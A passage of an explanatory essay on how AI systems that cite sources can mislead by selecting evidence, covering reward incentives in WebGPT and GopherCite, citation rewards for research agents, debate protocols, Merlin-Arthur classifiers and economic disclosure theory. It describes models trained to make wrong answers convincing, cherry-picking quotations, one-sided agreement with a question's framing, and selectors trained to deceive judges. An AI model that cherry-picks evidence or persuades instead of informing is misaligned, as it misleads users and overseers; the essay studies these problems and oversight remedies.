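The difficulty of the questions also matters. When 70% of answers are right, an extra point of approval on right answers adds 0.7 points to the total, while an extra point on wrong answers adds only 0.3. On harder questions, where perhaps 30% of answers are right, these weights swap, so making wrong answers more convincing raises total approval more. That fits what Nakano and colleagues expected of more challenging questions.

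Generating many answers and keeping the one that scores highest gives rare misleading answers more chances to appear. Suppose one answer in 50 is wrong but comes with a quotation that looks perfect. Among 64 independent attempts, there is a 73% chance of at least one such answer, though it still has to outscore the right answers to be chosen. GopherCite's results offer weak evidence of this problem. On questions that needed longer explanations, the version trained with reinforcement learning gave plausible answers less often when the team picked the top scorer from a larger number of attempts.

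Whether training raises *b* faster than *a* depends on the judge and on which improvements are easiest for the model to find, so the arithmetic doesn't establish that it will. Researchers have since tested this by training models on human approval and counting the wrong answers that people accept.

### What references do for raters

Supporters of references can accept the arithmetic and still want answers to include them. Nakano and colleagues argue that checking whether sources support a claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true. A clear procedure for checking support is also easier to write, so raters agree more often. Users can also follow the sources themselves.

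A model without references would have the same incentive to convince its raters and could do so by making things up, whereas references limit it to sources that exist. WebGPT also gave true answers on TruthfulQA more often than the GPT-3 models it was based on, so its training, including the use of references, did more good than harm on that test.

Developers can also use the reward model's scores to decide which questions a system should decline. On short factual questions, raters marked 80% of the best GopherCite model's answers as supported and plausible. When the model declined the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, raters marked more than 90% of the remaining answers as supported and plausible.

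These benefits don't contradict the warning about cherry-picking. References can reduce the number of wrong answers while making the remaining ones harder to reject, because checking a quotation doesn't reveal what the model left out. Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

### How research agents earn rewards for citations

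In recent recipes for training research agents, language models have largely replaced human raters. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, published the full recipe for an open agent that writes long reports. Part of its reward is for citations. A judge model reads each claim with the snippets cited for it, scores their support for the claim as 1, 0.5 or 0, and scores their relevance as 1 or 0. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, and

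citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to real snippets.

A report with nine fully supported claims gets the maximum reward of 1. If the agent adds an honest caveat that its source only partly supports, the caveat scores 0.67, which lowers the average to 0.97 and the reward to 0.98. If the source fully supported the caveat, the reward would stay at 1. So this formula gives no extra reward for counterevidence and sometimes lowers the reward for including it.

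Most of the training signal comes from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good report should contain. A language model writes them from a separate web search and adds to them after comparing several of the agent's reports. A rubric can require something that one report left out, which GopherCite's reward model could not do. Shao and colleagues found that switching off the citation reward made little difference to benchmark scores. But a rubric protects against omission only if the language model found the counterevidence and included it, and the team still lists selective citation among the possible harms of such agents.

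*Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a similar recipe, with 70% of the weight on rubrics, 15% on citations, and 5% each on format, number of searches and report length. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also combines support and format in a 60:40 ratio, and its judge reads the question, the claim and the cited snippet. The citation rewards in all three recipes measure how well the chosen sources support the claims, without accounting for anything else the agent read. Companies that sell research agents seldom publish such formulas, so commercial systems may work differently.

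Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, avoid the problem by rewarding citations only when the final answer is right. A right answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for well-cited reasoning, and a wrong answer scores zero. They also count at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from raising their scores by citing everything. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, their larger model answered 24.8% of questions correctly, compared with 18.9% when they rewarded correctness alone.

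This removes any reward for a convincing wrong answer, but it requires an answer key. Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,234 artificial questions with short, checkable answers. There is no answer key for questions such as whether a policy worked, and these questions give a selector the most evidence to choose from.

### Do users prefer answers with more citations?

If developers train on users' votes, the incentive depends on what users vote for. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two unnamed search models, and estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209, where zero means no relationship).

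For about 800 conversations, the team also had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear relationship with votes. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have won for other reasons, such as their length.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a randomized experiment with 4,927 Americans. Adding reference links to an AI search answer raised people's trust in it by the same amount whether or not the links were valid.

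Readers do pay some attention to citation quality. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations may be easier to notice than the irrelevant citations in Search Arena, which were often loosely related to the claim. A cherry-picked source should be even harder to notice because it does support the claim.

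A reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena could learn to reward answers for having more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found this in a preference model trained only on surface features of citations, but didn't prove that such rewards cause models to invent sources.

Better citations don't guarantee balance either. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave the best-supported answers of the research agents they audited. It cited every source it listed, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported by its sources. YouChat's agent listed three times as many sources but didn't cite two thirds of them, and 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Yet more than half of GPT-5's answers to debate questions were one-sided. When they asked it about the same debate from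 opposite sides, it tended to agree with whichever side the question favored, much as WebGPT had accepted the assumptions in its questions four years earlier.

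## The view that a rival selector exposes misleading evidence

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. In the fire example, a selector arguing for the kitchen could still quote its three best sentences, but a rival arguing for the wiring could then quote the inspector's other findings. Neither side has to be honest, but supporters of debate expect winning to be easier for the side that is right.

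In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from staying silent about what the other omitted. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues expect to hold for some questions and judges and perhaps not for others.

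They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement, and the debate ends when one side can't change the judge's mind again. Nobody has listed all the beaches and temperatures, but each side has used the objection it thought most damaging. If Alice can't answer Bob's last point, she probably had no better point left to raise.

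### How a short exchange can stand for a long source

Irving and colleagues give a more exact example about counting prime numbers. The same steps work for the fire report, provided that the two sides can make claims about the report as well as quote it:

1. Alice says that 14 of the 20 sentences favor the wiring, and Bob disputes this.
2. Alice has to give a count for each half of the report, say nine in the first ten sentences and five in the last ten. Bob has to say which count is wrong.
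3. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again picks the count he disputes.
4. After at most five splits they disagree about a single sentence, and the judge reads it.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of her two smaller counts must be false, because two true counts would add up to the true total. Bob can then trace the error to one sentence. If all her counts are true, Bob has no error to find. A source with a million sentences would need only 20 splits, and the judge would still read just one sentence.

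Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They considered a judge who can only make quick checks, whose running time grows moderately with the size of the question. Such a judge can settle problems whose solutions have a quickly checkable proof with the help of a single adviser, and any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE is a much larger class that includes finding the best move in a long board game. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake, so the researchers treat it as an analogy for what debate might do with people.

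### Two players and six pixels

Their experiment was close to pure evidence selection. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total. They couldn't misreport a pixel or say anything about it.

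The researchers trained the judge, a neural network, to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It still treated the pixels as random when the players had chosen them, which is selection neglect. The players chose pixels by search, running 10,000 trial continuations before each move and scoring them with the judge.

Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without precommitment, a rule that each player must state an answer before showing evidence and may not change it. Under this rule, the judge only compared the two digits the players named, whereas without it the liar won whenever the judge named any wrong digit. The table gives the judge's accuracy, which is also the honest player's win rate.

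| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no players | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate without precommitment | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| – honest player moves first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| – liar moves first | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Debate with precommitment | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| – honest player moves first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| – liar moves first | 86.7% | 90.4% |

Precommitment helps because the honest player knows which claim to refute. Suppose the digit is a 5. Without the rule, the liar can wait for the first pixel and then steer the judge towards a 3, a 6 or an 8, whichever that pixel left open. The honest player has three pixels to rule out nine digits. If the liar has to claim an 8 from the start, the honest player can choose all three pixels from places where a 5 and an 8 differ. The liar could still choose the best lie for each image, since the researchers played a separate game for every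 wrong digit and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if the liar won any of them.

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% reflects both better evidence and an easier question. A judge guessing between two digits would be right half the time, compared with a tenth of the time among ten. The games without precommitment are a cleaner comparison because the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels. In those games, debate raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 points with four.

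The result is still impressive because a random sample is hard to beat, as the fire report showed. The judge did better with a set of pixels, half of them chosen by a liar, than with a random sample of the same size. However, Irving and colleagues did not compare debate with a liar who chose every pixel, so the figures don't measure how much harm the rival prevented.

With precommitment and six pixels, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, and an 8 has ink almost everywhere that a 5 does. A 5 differs mainly in having gaps where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player could not reveal those gaps.

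Irving and colleagues attribute this limit to the rules of their game, but quotation has the same limit, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull showed. To point out something missing from the fire report, the rival has to make a claim about the whole report, such as "the report mentions no burn marks in the kitchen". If the claim is false, the other side can refute it with one quotation, so the lack of such a quotation is some evidence that the claim is true.

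The researchers also built a version for people, in which debaters argued freely over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. An honest player might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass, and the honest player can reply that grass would also be green at the edge of the rectangle. Each false explanation commits the liar to another claim that the honest player can check. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, although they played it only informally.

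### Debates in which each argument is one true fact

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed what happens if debaters can only reveal facts. In their model, called feature debate, the world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature. They each state an answer between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing one true feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that the debaters chose it. A debater's reward is

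|judge's final belief − opponent's answer| − |judge's final belief − own answer|,

so each wants the judge to end up closer to their own answer.

Debate works well in this model when one side has a few very strong facts. Suppose the fire report contains the sentence saying that the kitchen was undamaged, and that this sentence is 100 times as likely to appear if the fire began in the wiring. The other sentences are worth a factor of two each, as before. A lone selector arguing for the kitchen leaves the damning sentence out and brings the reader to 8 to 1 for the kitchen. If a rival can also show three sentences, it shows the strong one and two ordinary ones, and the odds become

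(100 × 2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 50,

or 50 to 1 for the wiring, a probability of 98%.

In the original report, where all 20 sentences are equally strong, debate helps less. Three sentences for the wiring cancel three for the kitchen, leaving the judge at even odds. That is far better than 8 to 1 for the wrong answer, but the full report gives 256 to 1 for the right one. Because both sides get equal turns, the judge can't tell that one had 14 sentences to choose from and the other had six. For independent evidence like this, Kovařík and Carey prove that the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides had left to show. Debaters who could make claims might address this by arguing over how many sentences support each side. Irving and colleagues think this kind of summary works perfectly when evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but they are less sure about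 more complicated combinations.

Feature debate can also lead the judge to the wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether all six fire doors in a building passed inspection, and they all did. Before the debate, the judge thinks each door is equally likely to have passed or failed. Each side can reveal three facts. The honest debater shows three doors that passed, while the opponent reveals three true but irrelevant facts. With three doors unseen, the judge puts the chance that all six passed at ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, and sides with the wrong answer. If one door had failed, its record alone would have settled the question. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one answer needs much more evidence than the other.

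More turns would solve this problem. If a question depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge will reach the right answer. But if it depends on even one more, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. A dishonest debater can also use up the other side's turns by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Until the honest debater reveals the solution, the judge believes the problem is fatal.

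On some questions, the judge changes sides with every new fact, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by swapping the order of the speakers. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Precommitment improved the pixel game by this test. With four pixels, moving second gave the honest player an advantage of 17.4 points without precommitment but only 2.9 points with it.

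### A helpful selector and a hostile one

Feature debate can guarantee a right answer only if someone knows how many facts a question depends on. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often two selectors succeeded with the same judge, and used those success rates to work out how informative the selected evidence had to be.

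The judge, Arthur, is a classifier that sorts items into two classes after seeing a small part of each item. Merlin picks parts to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks parts to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur sees one selector's part at a time without knowing which selector chose it, and he may answer "Don't know!".

Merlin's success alone proves little, because he and Arthur can develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. If Merlin shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, Arthur can be right every time without seeing anything that distinguishes a boat from an island. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin has to find parts that Morgana can't misuse.

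Wäldchen and colleagues measure two error rates, each taken from whichever class is worse:

- *c* is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's part.
- *s* is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. It is Arthur's false positive rate against a selector that is trying to fool him.

They measure how informative Merlin's parts are by their precision. For each item, they consider every item that contains the part Merlin picked and take the share that belongs to the same class. Precision is the average of these shares. With classes of equal size, 50% means that the parts are worthless as evidence, and 100% means that they settle the question. The theorem is

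precision ≥ 1 − *c* − (κ*s*/α) ÷ (1 − *c* + κ*s*/(α*B*)).

Here *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The number α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on items that contain a part Merlin could have used to convince Arthur. The number κ measures how much more tightly a group of features can be packed into a few items in one class than in the other.

Precision is at least 90% if the classes are equal in size, the selectors are equally successful, κ is 1 and both error rates are 5%. If Morgana is only half as successful as Merlin, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 85%, because some of Arthur's resistance may reflect her lack of skill. If the selectors are equally successful but κ is 6, the minimum falls to 71%.

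A small set of pictures shows why κ matters. In the first class, six pictures each contain a different fish, and a seventh contains six pieces of fruit. In the second class, six pictures each contain one of those pieces of fruit, and a seventh contains all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly. Morgana can fool him only on the two pictures with six items. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help predict the class.

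The guarantee applies only when there are two classes and every item has one right class. Measuring *c* and *s* requires a set of test items whose right classes are known. Nobody can yet compute κ for a complex dataset, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small. They conjecture that even if a dataset contains a group of features with a large κ, Merlin would have difficulty finding that group. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound, though the bound was loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

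They also showed that Morgana could expose a deliberate deception. Using census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men and penalized Merlin for showing the entry for sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin signalled the person's sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur did have to resist her, Merlin went back to showing the entry for sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, about the same as guessing.

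For this to work, Arthur has to judge each selector's evidence separately, whereas the judge in a debate sees both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues explain the difference with pairs of neighboring numbers, classed by whether the smaller number is odd or even. The number 3 alone doesn't reveal the class, because it appears in both (2, 3) and (3, 4). But Merlin and Arthur can agree that Merlin will always show the smaller number. In a debate, Morgana can only show the same number or the larger one, so Arthur uses the smallest number shown and is always right. If Arthur judges each number alone, Morgana can mislead him by sending the larger one. A debate can therefore produce right answers even if the winning evidence would prove nothing by itself, which matters to anyone who wants to use the quotations as reasons.

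### Rival selectors for product reviews

An earlier system, described in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), trained selectors to compete over text. It was designed to pick out the words that supported each possible verdict on a review. For the verdict "positive", one selector took words from positive reviews, while a rival took positive-sounding words from negative reviews. A third network predicted which selector had supplied the words.

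Chang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, this contest favors meaningful words. Suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The genuine selector can show it in up to 30% of cases but the impostor in at most 5%, because both can quote only words that appear in the review. A comma appears in nearly every review, so the impostor can show commas just as often, and the genuine selector gains nothing by using them as a code. It does best by choosing words that are much more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. This is the optimists' argument that the truth leaves more evidence, and here competition pushes the honest selector to use the evidence a liar would find hardest to match.

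The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another, which Wäldchen and colleagues call unrealistic for most data. They also object that it does not quantify how informative the selected words are when the players are imperfect. Their own theorem quantifies this without assuming independence, but it requires κ and α.

Competition during training also made the impostor selectors better at misleading people. One beer review was positive about the beer's appearance, and the genuine selector quoted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". To support the opposite verdict, the impostor chose "really light body like water", a remark about how the beer felt in the mouth. Chang and colleagues asked people to guess a review's verdict from the selected words alone, after warning them that some selections were meant to trick them. For hotel cleanliness, the misleading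 selections led people to the wrong verdict 69% of the time, often with words about other aspects of the hotel. These readers did not see a rival selection that could have corrected the misleading one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A rival can expose a false claim only by finding what is wrong with it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a liar breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can tell which part is false.

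Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. He has to pick a range almost at random, and he will usually pick one where Alice is right.

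Something similar could happen with a large archive. If a selector claims that none of 100,000 documents mentions an electrical fault, one quotation would refute the claim, but the rival first has to find the document. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier experiments on debate. One solution is to make each side write out its full argument in steps a person can check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out this way.

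Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim, breaking it down further. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. The stakes rise from round to round.
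5. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard.

In the example of the prime number, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time. She is wrong one time in ten and loses 0.9. Her average gain is

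0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has said only that there is a flaw somewhere, and Alice can't gain from his not knowing where it is. If all her claims were true and she knew it, she could gain overall by saying "too low" every time.

The researchers prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those findings would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4, and a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the claim that most studies support the drug. In a proof with 100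 essential steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can undermine the whole proof.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It is therefore better suited to weighing many independent findings than to checking a long chain of reasoning. Even without stability, an honest Bob with not much more computing power than a dishonest Alice can match her on average, as long as she makes only a few smaller claims per round. The upper bound on the computing power he needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim. The proof establishes only that a good Bob exists, because it uses the right answers to construct him, and real training would have to find him without them. In a revision dated July 2026, the researchers corrected their definition of stability after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

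### Judges who misread both sides

A rival that finds the right passage still needs a judge who understands why it matters. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to make a system safe. The requirements include a protocol that resists obfuscation and evidence that the debaters aren't holding back strong counterarguments during training. The developer must also be able to assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

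If a judge consistently misreads one side's evidence, giving both sides equal turns can work worse than showing the judge the full source. Suppose a judge of the fire report finds electrical evidence hard to follow and gives each sentence about the wiring a factor of 1.5 instead of two. After three sentences from each side, the judge's odds are 8 ÷ 1.5³, or about 2.4 to 1 for the kitchen. After six from each side, they are about 5.6 to 1 for the kitchen, so a longer debate makes the judge more confident in the wrong answer. If the same judge read all 20 sentences, the 14 about the wiring would outweigh the six about the kitchen, and the odds would be about 4.6 to 1 for the wiring.

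Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments because their conclusions already seem true. A debater who defends a popular falsehood may be hard to defeat. They suggest training judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and avoiding questions that people can't judge reliably. They also suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which would correct individual mistakes but not one that most of the judges share.

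## The view that readers can allow for what was left out

Debate relies on a rival to show what a selector left out. In 1981, two economists argued that a wary reader can sometimes allow for omissions without a rival's help. If a salesman can't lie, and customers know he would mention anything good about his product, they can infer that what he leaves out is bad.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box of apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside, but buyers can see only that the box holds between zero and 100. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale.

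Suppose every number is equally likely, and buyers who hear nothing pay for the average, 50 apples. Any seller with more than 50 would lose money by keeping quiet. Once those sellers announce their numbers, silence means 50 or fewer, and buyers pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then speak up too, so buyers pay a silent seller for only 12.5 apples, then 6, 3, 1.5, 0.5 and finally zero. Economists call this process unravelling. Vague statements don't help the seller either. A buyer who hears "at least six" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

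In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has *N* pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will conceal something only if the buyer's opinion of the product is then at least as high as the full truth would make it. The buyer therefore never underestimates the product. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average, so he can't overestimate it either. The salesman therefore reveals everything that matters to the buyer's opinion.

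The same reasoning works for the fire report if the selector can quote as many sentences as it likes and the reader knows that the report has 20. A reader who sees three kitchen sentences assumes that the other 17 favor the wiring, which gives odds of 16,384 to 1 for the wiring. The selector does better by showing all six kitchen sentences, but the reader then assumes that the other 14 favor the wiring and reaches odds of 256 to 1, the same as from reading the full report.

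### What three sentences are worth

Most answers are short, and a selector with room for only three sentences has an excuse to omit the rest of the evidence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* pieces of data. The salesman shows the *k* most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that no hidden piece is more favorable than the least favorable one shown.

In the fire example, a selector arguing for the kitchen will show three kitchen sentences whenever the report has three. Seeing them tells a wary reader only that the report contains at least three. If the fire began in the wiring, each sentence has a one in three chance of favoring the kitchen. The chance that fewer than three of the 20 do so is

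(1 + 20 × ½ + 190 × ¼) × (⅔)²⁰ ≈ 1.8%,

where the terms in the first bracket stand for reports with no kitchen sentences, one and two. So the selector can find its three sentences about 98.2% of the time if the wiring is to blame, and practically always if the kitchen is. The odds for the kitchen are

1 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 1.02 to 1,

or a probability of 50.4%, compared with 8 to 1 and 89% for the reader who trusted the selection. The wary reader avoids the wrong answer but is still a long way from the right one, because discounting the quotations doesn't bring back the 14 sentences about the wiring.

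The reader learns much more when the selector has too few supporting sentences to fill the space. If it shows only two kitchen sentences when it had room for three, the other 18 must favor the wiring, and the odds for the wiring are 65,536 to 1. Differences in strength can also help. If a restaurant displays its best three customer ratings out of 20, and they are 6, 6 and 5 out of 10, none of the others can be higher than 5, whereas three ratings of 10 would not limit what the others could be.

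### What the reader has to know

The figure of 1.02 to 1 is right only if the reader knows that the selector wanted to argue for the kitchen. The same three sentences can be much stronger evidence if they come from someone else.

| Who chose the three kitchen sentences | Odds for the kitchen |
|---|---|
| A selector that always argues for the kitchen | 1.02 to 1 |
| Probably a random draw, with a 10% chance of that selector | 2.8 to 1 |
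| A random draw | 8 to 1 |
| A selector that argues for the kitchen only when most of the report does | 24 to 1 |

An honest selector's quotations are stronger evidence than a random sample because its choice of side reflects all 20 sentences. A reader who treats every selector as a partisan loses that information. But a 10% suspicion that a partisan chose the sentences is enough to remove most of the weight of a random sample, because a partisan almost always produces three kitchen sentences and a random draw seldom does.

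Customers can assume that a salesman wants a sale. An AI assistant's aim is harder to guess, especially if training has rewarded it for convincing answers in general. It may argue for the kitchen with one user and the wiring with another, depending on how they word the question.

The reader also needs to know how much evidence there was to choose from. If the report had only three sentences, the three kitchen sentences would be the whole report and would justify the full odds of 8 to 1. If it had five sentences, they would justify 3.8 to 1, and if it had ten, 1.4 to 1. A reader who thinks the 20-sentence report has only five will therefore still lean towards the kitchen, even after correctly allowing for the selector's aim. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data a salesman has, but left it open. A search assistant can choose from the whole web, so three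 ordinary passages supporting its answer should count for very little.

Unravelling also fails if the selector might not have the evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose half of 100 sellers have good products, and a fifth of the tests are inconclusive for good and bad products alike. Forty sellers announce good results, 40 hide bad ones, and 20 have nothing to report. Ten of those 20 have good products, so a buyer who meets a silent seller should put the chance of a good product at 10 in 60, or 17%. If every test gave a clear result, that chance would be zero. Similarly, a research agent that stopped after two documents may have left out counterevidence because it never saw it.

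Finally, all these calculations assume that the selector can't forge quotations. Grossman assumes that checking is free and that buyers can enforce a guarantee. If the seller could safely lie, he would claim that every box held 100 apples.

### Asking for more, or asking in order

A reader with more time can make the selector's job harder. Suppose the reader will consider the kitchen only if the selector produces ten sentences supporting it. The selector can do this 96% of the time if the fire began in the kitchen but only 9% of the time if it began in the wiring, so ten such sentences favor the kitchen by about 10 to 1, even when the reader knows the selector is partisan. The selector fails with the original report because it has only six such sentences.

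Antic and Chakraborty (2022), in *Selected Facts*, work out when a selector can get a bad proposal accepted even though it must reveal a minimum number of true facts. In the simplest version, every possible set of facts is equally likely, and the reader accepts a proposal if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The selector can always get a bad proposal accepted if it can pair each set of facts that makes the proposal bad with a different set that makes it good, where the two share at least the required number of facts. It reveals only the shared facts, so the reader can't tell which of the two sets is true. Requiring more facts leaves fewer such pairs.

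In a result by the economists Fishman and Hagerty, the reader gains by limiting the selector's choice rather than by asking for more evidence. The reader puts the pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order. If the selector shows the fifth piece, the reader assumes that the first four were unfavorable, so the selector does best to show the earliest favorable piece.

For the fire report, the reader could ask for the first three kitchen sentences and their positions. If the six kitchen sentences are spread evenly, the third comes at about the ninth sentence. The selector has therefore skipped six wiring sentences, and the odds are 2⁶ ÷ 2³, or 8 to 1, in favor of the wiring. The reader still sees only three sentences, all supporting the kitchen, but now reaches the right answer. An AI system could supply such positions for a single document, though the natural order for the web is less clear.

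### Choosing what to check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the reader sets the rules. Suppose a job applicant has worked for two employers, and each would give a performance score between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. A new employer wants to hire the applicant if the two scores average at least one half, but has time to call only one previous employer. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are.

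If the new employer always calls the first former employer and hires on a score of at least one half, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Letting the applicant choose which former employer to call, with the same pass mark, is no better, because the applicant will name the one who gave the higher score. That score is at least one half for three quarters of applicants, although only half deserve the job.

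The solution is to let the applicant choose but raise the pass mark to two thirds, which allows for the selection and reduces mistakes to one in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better in this example. Some mistakes are unavoidable because one call can't distinguish an applicant with two good scores from everyone who has only one. If the employer accepts the first score as proof, people who did well only in the first job get in, and the same happens with the second.

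Random checks work better in other cases. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and deserves the new job if at least two went well. The best rule that doesn't use chance makes mistakes in a quarter of cases. A better rule is to ask the applicant to name two jobs that went well, then call one of those employers at random. An applicant with only one success has to lie about one of the two, and the call exposes the lie half the time, so mistakes fall to 3/16 of cases, or about 19%.

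Readers can use the same method against omission. The reader of the fire report could ask the selector to label each of the 20 sentences with the answer it favors, instead of accepting three quotations, and then check three random labels against the source. To claim that most of the report favors the kitchen, the selector would have to mislabel at least five of the 14 wiring sentences. The three checks would catch at least one of those false labels about 60% of the time.

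### When a rival can do the reader's work

Debate may still help readers who know too little to allow for selection themselves. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the reader is sophisticated and well informed. It isn't generally enough for a reader who lacks either quality, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

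Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that everything is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Two selectors, one arguing for the wiring and the other for the kitchen, meet this condition, but two drug companies whose products share a side effect do not, even if they compete for customers.

The selectors also need enough room to present their evidence, as Kovařík and Carey found with feature debate. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is expensive, each party may disclose less because others are disclosing, and adding a party can leave the reader worse off.

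### Steering a reader who knows everything

A selector can sometimes steer even a perfectly rational reader who knows the selector's aim and sees everything it finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome.

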